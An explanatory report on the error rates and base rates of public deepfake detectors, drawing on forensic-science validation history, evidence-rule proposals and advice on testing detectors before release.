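# Error Rates and Base Rates in Deepfake Detectors Used by the Public

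## What public detectors do and the two ways they go wrong

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that artificial intelligence (AI) has made or altered to pass for authentic. A deepfake detector takes an item (one image, video or recording) and reports whether AI made or altered it. Until recently, mostly researchers, investigators and specialist journalists used these tools. Google gave its detector to selected journalists and researchers in 2025, then opened it in October 2026 to anyone who signs in (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google says people now make a million verification requests a day.

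A detector flags an item when it classifies the item as AI-made or altered. It can go wrong by flagging a real item (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a fake (a miss). How often each error happens and what a user can conclude from a result depend first on the kind of tool.

### Four kinds of tool

Most websites that offer "AI detection" run a classifier, a model trained on large collections of real and fake items to tell them apart. The user uploads a file and within seconds gets a score, a verdict or both. DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and BitMind are free image classifiers whose makers disclose neither the design nor the training data, according to *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026). Hiya, one of the tools in DW's *Synthetic audio detectors tested*, classifies voices, and its maker promises a result from one second of audio.

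A high score from a classifier means that the item resembles the fakes in the training collection. It is weak evidence about other kinds of fakes. Two staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS found this in tests in February 2024, which they describe in the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. A plugin built to spot faces from one family of image generator did well on those faces, but it rated an image from Midjourney, which uses a different technique, as likely a real person. Results can also differ between copies of the same item. The downloaded file of an AI-made robocall imitating President Biden was rated 74% likely fake, but when they recorded the call and submitted the recording, it was rated highly likely real. The products have changed since then, but they still depend on their training data. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy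 synthetic visual media*, conclude that a negative result never rules out a generator that was missing from the classifier's training data, and that a positive one reveals little about who made the item or why.

Forensic viewers such as FotoForensics, Forensically and the InVID & WeVerify plugin display traces that editing may have left in an image and leave the verdict to the user. One common method, error level analysis, saves the image again at a known compression quality and maps how much each region changes. A patch pasted in from another photograph often stands out because its compression history is different. A sharp edge or a block of text can also stand out, so the user has to decide whether a region was edited. Any error rate for a forensic viewer is therefore the error rate of the tool together with its operator. As Rettinger and colleagues point out, an investigator can see each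 step and explain it in court. But these methods depend on a mismatch between regions, and an image that a model generated whole may have none.

A single tool can combine several kinds of check. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a plugin that offers forensic analysis, a synthetic-image classifier and a reader for signed origin records. The plugin also compares each image with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have exposed.

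Watermark readers look for a signal that an AI tool's maker deliberately added to its output. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, embeds a mark in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio. People cannot perceive the mark, and it can survive a screenshot, which would strip out ordinary metadata. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public site that reads it. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools, and its front page carries the notice "This is not a general AI detector."

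A mark found by a watermark reader is strong evidence of AI involvement. In the summer of 2026, a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture, even though users had shared it as screenshots. Google acknowledges that in very rare cases its reader detects a mark in an item that never had one. OpenAI, which runs a reader for its own marks, warns on its help page that a detected signal does not show who created the content, or that the content is accurate or in its proper context.

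A missing mark does not show that an item is real. The item may come from a tool whose maker does not take part, including many open-source models, or from a time before the maker joined. Cropping, compression or heavy editing may also have removed the mark. Google's public site tells users that "Watermark not detected" does not entirely rule out AI, and in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI likewise promises no firm conclusion when its tool finds nothing. Google's help page for its Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, is worded more loosely. It tells users that no mark means Google's AI did not make or edit the item, but acknowledges further down that many alterations can defeat detection. Gemini's SynthID check also covers only Google's own tools, so it can miss an OpenAI image that the public site would recognise.

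Several of these readers also check Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that list the device or software used to make it and any later edits. They can hold far more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot does not preserve them. A valid signature shows that the record has not changed since it was signed. As Jia and colleagues note, it cannot reveal unrecorded edits or establish that the scene is true.

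Finally, many people ask a chatbot. In June 2025, after Israel's airstrikes on Iran, a video of a bombed-out airport drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether it was real. The video was AI-made, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). A chatbot's reply may rest on a watermark check, a web search or only a general-purpose model's assessment of the image, and the user often cannot tell which. Chatbots make mistakes with both fake and real material. Full Fact found that Grok had taken an AI image of burning ambulances for a real scene. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that three leading chatbots mostly failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora once the visible watermark was gone. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven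 chatbots ten real press photographs, in a test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, and all seven failed to identify the photos' provenance correctly, according to an AFP story on RNZ (2025). A chatbot's opinion that an item "looks real" is very weak evidence on its own, but a chatbot can be useful when it links to the original photograph or a fact-check, because the user can open the link.

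### How a score becomes a verdict

A classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1 or between 0% and 100%, and the detector flags items that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags an item that scores 0.55 but not one that scores 0.45, even though the scores are close. Someone who sees only the word "fake" cannot tell whether the score was 0.55 or 0.99.

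Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch more fakes but also flag more real items, and raising it would do the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some real items score higher than some fakes. The developer normally chooses the threshold, and the user never sees that choice. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. They used a tool's own verdict where it gave one and applied a threshold of 0.5 where it gave only a score. They told chatbots to answer with only a number from 0 to 100 so that they could treat them the same way.

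Many detectors judge only still frames, so their frame scores have to be combined to judge a video. For these detectors, Lin and colleagues took ten frames from each video. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the frames that did; otherwise they averaged all ten. Under this rule, a video with nine frames at 0.1 and one at 0.6 scores 0.6 and is flagged, while a plain average would be 0.15. They chose the rule because a forger may alter only a moment of a video, but it also means that one odd frame can get a real video flagged.

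A detector's score is easy to misread. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive report the estimated chance that an image is fake, so 95% means "probably fake". BitMind reports its confidence in its verdict, so a 95% score can accompany a verdict of "real". Rettinger and colleagues had to invert those scores before they could compare the three tools. A score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance that an item is fake unless someone has checked that about 80% of items with that score are fake. A score that passes this check is called calibrated.

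Some tools can also return a third result, inconclusive, instead of classifying the item. Google's help page for Gemini says this commonly happens because the image has too little detail to carry a mark or because the edit was too small.

### Counting the errors

Each item is either fake or real, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a detector flags 70% of fakes and 8% of real items, and users submit 1,000 items of which 100 are fake.

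| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 72 (false alarms) | 142 |
| Not flagged | 30 (misses) | 828 | 858 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The detection rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags: 70 of 100, or 70%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the detector flags: 72 of 900, or 8%. Many papers call it the false-positive rate, or give its complement, specificity, which here is 92%.
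- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of fakes among all the items: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The predictive value is the share of flagged items that really are fake: 70 of 142, or about 49%.

A developer can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in advance, on items whose origin is known. The base rate depends on what people submit, so it will differ between a fact-checking desk and a family group chat. The predictive value depends on all three.

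Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure instead, the share of all verdicts that are right. NewsGuard quotes one company, AI or Not, as claiming 98.9%. Such a figure merges the two kinds of error and depends heavily on the mix of real and fake items in the test. The detector in the table is right 898 times in 1,000, an accuracy of 89.8%, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right 900 times. Most of the items Lin and colleagues tested were fake, so a dummy tool that called everything fake was more accurate on the videos than all three commercial tools they tried.

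### When the names of the errors trade places

Anyone comparing studies should check which class each one calls "positive". If it is "fake", a false positive is a real item flagged as fake (a false alarm), but if it is "real", a false positive is a fake that passed as real (a miss). "False acceptance" also means a miss, because the term comes from identity checks, where a system should accept the genuine person and reject impostors. One paper's false-positive rate and another's false-acceptance rate can therefore measure opposite errors, although the terms sound alike.

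The paper by Lin and colleagues shows how easily the two errors can be confused. They report a false-acceptance rate of 0% for a model that called every item fake, which makes sense only if the rate counts fakes that passed as real. Yet they say the commercial tool Hive Moderation, which had a rate of 65.96% on videos, strongly tends to misclassify real videos as fake. The arithmetic supports the opposite reading, that Hive tends to miss fakes. The model that called everything fake was right on 81.5% of the 173 videos, which implies that 141 fakes and 32 real videos were scored (the paper's own description of the set gives 146 and 27). A rate of 65.96% is 93 out of 141, and no whole number out of 32 or 27 produces it. Combined with Hive's overall accuracy of 44.51%, these counts imply that it missed 93 fakes and wrongly flagged about 3 real videos. A newsroom relying on the paper's description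 would think Hive wrongly flagged about two-thirds of real videos, when it actually missed about two-thirds of the fakes.

### Two questions that sound alike

The share of fakes that a detector flags is easy to confuse with the share of its flags that are correct. In the table, the detector flags 70 of the 100 fakes, or 70%. It raises 142 flags in total, so only 49% of its flags are correct. Developers usually publish the first figure because they can measure it on a test set. Someone looking at a flagged video of a neighbour or a candidate needs the second, which changes with the share of fakes among the submitted items even if the detector stays the same.

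## What forensic science learned from methods used before they were tested

For most of the twentieth century, forensic experts testified in American courts without knowing the detection rate or false-alarm rate of their methods. In a practice called feature comparison, an examiner compared a trace from a crime scene (a fingerprint, a bite mark, a hair, or the scratches a gun leaves on its ammunition) with a sample from a suspect, and told the jury whether the two matched. People trusted this practice because it seemed to work and the experts were confident. Researchers began seriously counting errors only after innocent people had gone to prison. They ran into questions that anyone testing a deepfake detector also faces, such as how many trials are enough and how to score an answer of "I can't tell".

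### How the methods got into court

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a scientific technique needed general acceptance in its field before an expert could testify about it. The rule did not require an error rate, and the field usually consisted of the people who practised the technique. The Illinois Supreme Court had already admitted fingerprint evidence in 1911, citing reference works that called the method reliable based on experience. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court admitted a comparison between a suspect's teeth and a wound on a murder victim's nose. The judges acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people by bite marks, but thought jurors could look at the photographs and casts themselves. Later courts cited rulings like these as precedent.

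*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review for President Obama by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes examiners who testified that they were "100 percent certain" or that their error rate was "essentially zero". Firearms analysts had long claimed near-perfect accuracy. Fingerprint examiners had a reputation for infallibility, although nobody had run adequate studies of how often they were wrong.

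DNA analysis undermined this confidence, though it had problems of its own at first. When it reached the courts in the late 1980s, people called it infallible too, but laboratories had no validated rules for deciding when two DNA patterns matched, and a New York court excluded the evidence in a 1989 case. Scientists from inside and outside forensics then worked out reliable procedures, which made it possible to use DNA to show when an older method had been wrong. By 2016, DNA re-examination had exonerated 342 defendants, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony.

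Congress ordered a wider review, which the National Research Council published as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). The report concluded that much forensic evidence, including bite-mark and firearm identification, reached juries "without any meaningful scientific validation". Many of the comparison fields had no system for determining error rates and no studies of how rare the features they compared were. The report described a fragmented profession with uneven training, few common standards and little peer-reviewed research, rather than blaming a few bad analysts.

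### What the hair reviews counted

In 2002, FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to recheck hairs that the bureau's examiners had compared under a microscope in real cases. Of 80 hairs the examiners had found indistinguishable from a known person's hair, 9 (11%) came from somebody else. That 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. Like the predictive value of a detector's flags, it depends on the base rate, which here is how often investigators had sent in hair from the right person.

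From 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI also reviewed what hair examiners had told juries, working with the Innocence Project, which helps wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to the first results, announced in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), at least 90% of the trial transcripts contained erroneous statements, and 26 of 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or in laboratory reports. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports that examiners made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which their testimony incriminated the defendant, and in 33 of the 35 or more that ended in a death sentence.

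According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), one common error was to state or imply that a hair could have come from only one person. Another was to attach a statistical weight to the match. Microscopic comparison supports neither claim, because different people's hair can look the same and no sound study had established how often it does. The review counted overstatements, not wrong matches, so its 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the hairs belonged to other people.

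### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST distinguished whether a method can work from whether it worked in a given case. A method has foundational validity when empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same answer on the same evidence a second time, and reproducible means that different examiners agree.

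Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have used it properly, and must not claim more than the studies support. If a method's false-positive rate is 1 in 50, the examiner may not imply that it is lower. The examiner should also show that the samples in the studies were relevant to the evidence in the case, because a low error rate on clear fingerprints is weak evidence of accuracy on a smudged one.

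The kind of study PCAST demanded depended on how much human judgement a method involves. Laboratories that analyse DNA from one person follow precisely defined steps, and researchers can measure the reliability of each step. A fingerprint or firearms examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough, and no written procedure fully captures those decisions. PCAST therefore treated the examiner's judgement as a black box and called for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples whose true origin the researchers know, and the researchers count the wrong answers. It wanted more than one such study, by more than one group, under conditions like those of real casework. It did not accept experience, certification or professional consensus as a substitute.

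A study's design can hide errors. In a closed-set test, the true source of every questioned sample is among the known samples, so an examiner can find some answers by elimination. In real cases, the true source may not be among them. PCAST compared older firearms studies with one another and concluded that many had understated the false-positive rate at least 100-fold.

Bite-mark comparison did worst in PCAST's evaluation. In the few studies available, the false-positive rate typically exceeded 10%, and examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Firearms analysis fell short because only one suitable study existed. Fingerprint comparison passed, but PCAST thought its false-positive rate was higher than many jurors would expect.

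### The fingerprint and firearms studies

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the FBI's black-box test of fingerprint examiners. In the test, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind a finger leaves by accident, and a clean print from a known person. Among latent prints that the examiners judged good enough for identification, they compared 4,083 pairs from different people and wrongly declared a match in 6. They wrongly ruled out a match much more often, in 450 of 5,969 pairs from the same person, or 7.5%. Five examiners made all the false matches, while 85% of examiners wrongly excluded someone at least once.

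*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014), done at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory for the Defense Department, tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases from 25 pistols of the same model. Each examiner received 15 separate problems, each pairing one questioned case with three from a known gun. The questioned case came from the known gun in five problems and from a different gun in ten, so examiners could not find matches by elimination. The examiners declared 22 false matches, 20 of which came from five examiners.

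PCAST calculated both false-positive rates from conclusive answers only. It set beside them a second fingerprint study, by the Miami-Dade police laboratory.

| Study | False matches among conclusive answers on different-source pairs | Observed rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
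| Ames, cartridge cases | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The upper bound is the highest error rate that the results can reasonably support, at 95% confidence. PCAST reported it because the observed rate comes from a limited number of trials and may be low by chance. A small study in which nobody erred would have an observed rate of zero, which examiners had already been claiming without any study. In a criminal trial, an estimate that is too low harms the defendant. The bound also gets closer to the observed rate as the data accumulate. It is nearly double the observed rate in the FBI study, which recorded 6 errors, but only about 40% higher in the Ames study, which recorded 22.

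A confidence bound accounts only for chance. The error rates in the two fingerprint studies differ 25-fold, far more than either bound allows for. Recording mistakes may explain part of the gap, since 35 of the 42 Miami-Dade errors looked clerical. Without those, the rate falls to 7 in 960, or 1 in 137, which is still more than four times the FBI's figure. The prints, the examiners and the test procedure all differed, and no one could have calculated how much that mattered from either study alone.

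### What an inconclusive answer counts as

Examiners may also answer that the evidence is inconclusive. In the Ames study, they did so for 735 of the 2,178 comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns, about a third, but for only 11 of the 1,090 comparisons between cases from the same gun. The false-positive rate depends on how the 735 inconclusive answers are counted.

| Inconclusive answers count as | Calculation | False-positive rate |
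|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Neither (left out) | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The Ames study reported a false positive rate of 1.0%, without counting inconclusive answers as errors. Practitioners defend this approach by arguing that an examiner who declines to conclude has accused nobody, and that worn or smeared marks sometimes carry too little information for an answer. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun on fine marks alone when its make and model fit, which would help explain why most of the inconclusive answers came from comparisons involving different guns.

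PCAST left inconclusive answers out when it calculated error rates. A jury that hears about a match wants to know how often a definite answer is wrong, and including inconclusive answers in the denominator lowers the reported error rate without making any match more trustworthy.

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that "inconclusive" is an error when the marks contain enough information to decide. A scoring rule that treats it as correct lets an examiner earn a perfect record by declining every hard problem, and volunteers who know they are being tested have a reason to decline them. The imbalance in the Ames data gives this argument some force, because an innocent suspect needs the examiner to say the gun does not match.

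The 34.8% figure combines 22 false matches with 735 failures to clear a gun that didn't fire the shot, so it overstates how often examiners incriminate the wrong gun. The two outcomes have very different consequences. Publishing separate counts of false matches, inconclusive results and correct exclusions lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. Likewise, if a detector can return an inconclusive result, its false-alarm rate means little unless the developer also says how many real items the tool declined to judge.

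### The replies to PCAST and later criticism

Prosecutors and laboratories immediately objected to the PCAST report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), writing on behalf of 2,500 district attorneys and 40,000 assistants, told President Obama it had substantial concern about the report's logic. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that the report portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavourably. The FBI (2016) agreed that courts should hold forensic science to high standards, but argued that PCAST had invented its own criteria and overlooked published studies that met them.

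PCAST asked for the studies it was said to have missed, and in an addendum PCAST (2017) reported that the Justice Department had none to add. The department made a better argument in a January 2021 statement. It denied that black-box studies of PCAST's design were the only legitimate way to establish an error rate, and that feature comparison is a form of measurement that has to meet measurement science's standards. This argument has some merit, because a laboratory's real error rate depends on its whole procedure. Many laboratories have a second examiner check each match, and in Ulery and colleagues' comparison of different examiners' answers on the same pairs, a second opinion would have caught all six false matches. But the check is weaker if the second examiner knows the first one's answer.

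Statisticians have since made the opposite criticism, that the studies make examiners look too accurate. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, noted that participants volunteer, so they may be better than the average examiner, and that many leave some problems unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry found signs that the unanswered problems were not a random selection, in which case ignoring them understates the errors. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, concluded that the flaws were so serious that the error rates of firearms examiners are unknown.

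Courts have become slightly stricter about forensic testimony. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's Supreme Court held that a trial judge should not have let an examiner testify, with no caveats, that crime-scene bullets came from the defendant's gun.

### How far the comparison with detectors holds

A classifier is an objective method by PCAST's definitions, since a machine applies it without human judgement. PCAST did not require black-box studies for objective methods, but only because researchers could measure each step separately. A classifier computes its output from a very large number of learned weights that nobody can check one at a time, so it needs a black-box study as much as a firearms examiner does.

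Testing a detector is far easier than testing people. Ames needed 218 volunteers to obtain 2,178 answers about different guns, while a developer can run a classifier on tens of thousands of real photographs in an afternoon. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of real items would produce about 800 false alarms in 10,000, enough to measure the rate closely and compare it between phone and press pictures. A classifier's results also don't depend on fatigue, on who volunteers or on awareness of being tested. Software makers therefore have much less excuse for not measuring their error rates than fingerprint bureaus had in 1911.

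Test results for detectors go out of date much sooner, though. A firearms study from 2014 is still somewhat relevant to the same model of pistol, but a detector's targets change every few months as companies release new generators, and forgers can alter a fake until it passes. The false-alarm rate may hold up better than the detection rate because real photographs change more slowly than fakes, although new phone cameras process their pictures increasingly heavily. PCAST's requirement that test samples be relevant to the case is therefore harder to meet for detectors than it was for fingerprints. A developer may meet it for last year's generators but have no evidence about the one that made the clip in question.

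A black-box study does not require access to the method, so outsiders can count the errors of a commercial detector even if its maker discloses nothing. But they cannot find out whether the test items were in the training data, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is, or whether the maker has replaced the model since the test. Replacement is a bigger problem for detectors than for forensic examiners, whose skills change slowly, because a website can change its classifier overnight and keep the same name.

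The largest difference between forensic science and deepfake detection is how errors are discovered. Forensic scientists learned of their mistakes because DNA testing gave an independent answer to the same question, sometimes decades later. Deepfake detection has only partial equivalents. A watermark can prove that a detector missed a fake, and an original recording with a well-documented history can prove a false alarm. Many items have neither, so most of a public detector's mistakes will probably go unnoticed, and its makers will have to look for them deliberately.

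### The known error rate in court, and Rule 707

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the general-acceptance test in federal courts. Judges must now decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. The court suggested they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. These factors are guidance, and the court set no maximum error rate, which helps explain how firearms and bite-mark experts went on testifying for years after 1993 without a measured error rate. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires an expert to use reliable principles and methods and to apply them reliably. PCAST meant its two kinds of validity to correspond to those two requirements.

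Rule 702 governs expert witnesses but not software. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A witness who uploaded a video to a free detector and printed the result would be in much the same position.

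Proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, decided not to send it forward and rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and the committee's draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges would also consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and whether anyone has validated it in circumstances like those of the case.

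A detector's maker could meet these conditions with a good black-box study. But the draft note does not specify how low a "low rate of error" must be or separate false alarms from misses. A tool that rarely flags real videos but misses two-thirds of fakes could provide good evidence that a flagged video is fake but poor evidence that an unflagged one is genuine.

The rule is not in force and may never be. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment, which is true of the published wording, but the committee's project did survive. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving closer to shelving the work on AI rules.

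The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes. Under the draft, a party who calls a recording a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

The committee has hesitated partly because such disputes seem rare. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a survey of federal judges in which 15 of 931 respondents said that a litigant had challenged an item in their court as a deepfake. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. One judge reported a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an indictment. The public record gives no sign that a forensic examination exposed the recordings or that AI made them.

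At the committee's meeting in October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told members that she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge under Rule 901(c). They include odd metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and a missing original file, but not a detector's result.

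## How to test a detector before release

Most of the work in a black-box study of a detector is deciding what to claim, collecting items that resemble what the public will upload, and finding out which of them are fake without using another detector. Counting the errors is easy. The order of these steps matters, because careful scoring cannot make up for badly chosen items.

### Write down the claim

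The claim "detects deepfakes" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the types of media and manipulation, who will use the detector, and what they will use its verdict to decide. The maker of a photo detector might write: "The tool flags photographs of people in which AI generated the whole image or replaced a face. Members of the public will upload pictures from their phones to decide whether to share them." Phone users upload screenshots and forwarded copies, so the test needs to include them. The number of tolerable errors depends on the decision. A false alarm that stops someone forwarding a picture does less harm than one that makes a newsroom drop a true story.

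The list of manipulations needs the most thought, because AI now alters many genuine pictures. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images and judged the hardest group to be real photographs that a phone's AI editing feature had changed in one small area. A developer has to decide before the test whether such a picture counts as fake. Dubbed video raises the same question. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), a collection of suspicious media that circulated in 2024, treated the pictures in a dubbed video as real if only the sound had changed, and as fake if AI had also reshaped the speaker's mouth to fit the new words. Its labellers sometimes confused the two cases.

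A developer may claim that a detector catches only some kinds of deepfake, as long as the developer states which kinds. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot test of image detectors that covered only images made entirely by AI (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators*, 2025). A good result on that test would not be evidence that a detector can spot a face swap.

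The developer should also write down the pass mark before the test, for example that the tool may flag at most 1% of real photographs. Someone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the tool look good.

### Collect real items like those people will upload

Developers tend to neglect the real photographs in a test set. Anyone with a generator can make ten thousand fakes overnight and be certain of their origin, but a real photograph has to come from a person who consents to its use, and somebody has to verify its source.

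Collections used to test deepfake detectors often contain far more fakes than real items. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier video collections, including FakeAVCeleb, with 500 real videos and 19,500 fakes, and the second version of Celeb-DF, with 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes. The MNW benchmark, a joint project of Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, contains more than 50,000 items that the team generated. All of these are fake, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. The benchmark's only real items are in a separate group of field cases from WITNESS.

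The real items in the test set should have gone through the same processing as the items the public will check. Social platforms compress and resize whatever people post, and messaging apps do so again when people forward it. A developer can start with originals of known history, then post and download them, forward them through a messaging app, take screenshots, crop them and add captions. After Chandra and colleagues retrained image detectors on part of their collection, the detectors were on average 9% less accurate on images with text over them.

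The set also needs photographs from current phones, which automatically merge several exposures, sharpen edges and smooth skin. It needs to cover many languages and skin tones. It should include strange but genuine items, because people upload what they already doubt. The 21 real images in VendorBench-100 are selfies, portraits and casual indoor and outdoor shots, so the tools' false-alarm rates are probably lower on them than on the pictures people argue about.

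The real and fake items in a test set should differ only in whether they are fake. If the real photographs come from a ten-year-old archive and the fakes are new, a classifier can separate them by the age of the camera. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors appeared accurate because the real and fake images differed in JPEG compression. The developer should therefore put the fakes through the same apps, crops and screenshots as the real items.

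### Collect fakes, and hold some generators back

Roca and colleagues argue that a test should include fakes from as many generators as possible, with relatively few from each. They took 250 images from each image generator and ten videos from each video generator, and included items that a forger might produce to escape detection. For audio, they made 10,000 clips with 40 voice-generation methods, then made three altered copies of each clip, one with random noise, one with background sounds and one stretched in time.

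Developers should leave some generators, along with their earlier versions, out of training entirely to measure how the detector handles generators it wasn't trained on. Chandra and colleagues found that two ready-made video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. After the team retrained the detectors on part of the collection, which included other diffusion videos, the gap shrank to 5.4%. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 23 versions of open detectors on 2.6 million images from 291 generators and found none that worked well throughout.

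The developer should publish one detection rate for generators in the training data and another for generators outside it. The second is the better guide to how well the detector will work on generators released after its launch.

### Establish the truth without a detector

The most reliable label comes from whoever made the item. For its OpenMFC evaluations of media forensics, NIST recommended that the people altering the images keep a manipulation journal, a log that links each altered image to its original and records the changes. Likewise, a volunteer who took a photograph can supply the original file.

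Items collected from the internet have no such log. Chandra and colleagues had seven people search for each item's original source, using reverse image search and quotations, and consult articles by professional fact-checkers. The labellers then looked for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of step with the voice. When they couldn't classify an item, they marked it "unknown" and left it out of the test, which probably made the test easier than real use.

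The labelling was weakest for audio, because a skilled human impersonator can sound like a cloned voice. When the sources did not settle whether a recording was fake, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. A fake that fooled the commercial detectors was therefore less likely to be labelled fake, which makes those detectors look more accurate. The best commercial audio detector reached 89% accuracy, against 82% for images and 78% for video. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling probably explains much of the strong audio result.

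The benchmark by Roca and colleagues labels a WITNESS field case "likely authentic" when experts, who use detection tools in their work, find no evidence of AI manipulation. A detector that misses the same manipulations as the experts would therefore appear to be right about those cases.

Labelling errors also limit how small a false-alarm rate anyone can measure. If 2% of the "real" items are undiscovered fakes, a perfect detector will flag them all and seem to have a 2% false-alarm rate. Chandra and colleagues had the head of the labelling team recheck a tenth of the data, and the second label differed for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio items and 9% of images. Most of those disagreements involved the "unknown" label. Conflicts between real and fake affected 2.1% of videos, 0.6% of audio items and none of the images. Labels like these are good enough for comparing weak detectors, but testers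 could not use them to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for video.

### Blind the testers, fix the version, date the result

The people who label the items should not see the detector's verdicts, and the people who run the detector should not see the labels. A developer testing its own product should have a separate team build the test set, as NIST advised for OpenMFC. File names should not reveal the labels either. Deshmukh and colleagues gave their images neutral names such as 001.jpg because some of the systems they tested were chatbots that can read file names, and a name containing "fake" would have revealed the answer.

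Before the test, the developer should freeze the software version, the threshold, how the tool prepares each file and the rule for combining partial results. For example, Neural Defend, a commercial service in VendorBench-100, returns scores from several sub-checks for each image, and Deshmukh and colleagues used the highest.

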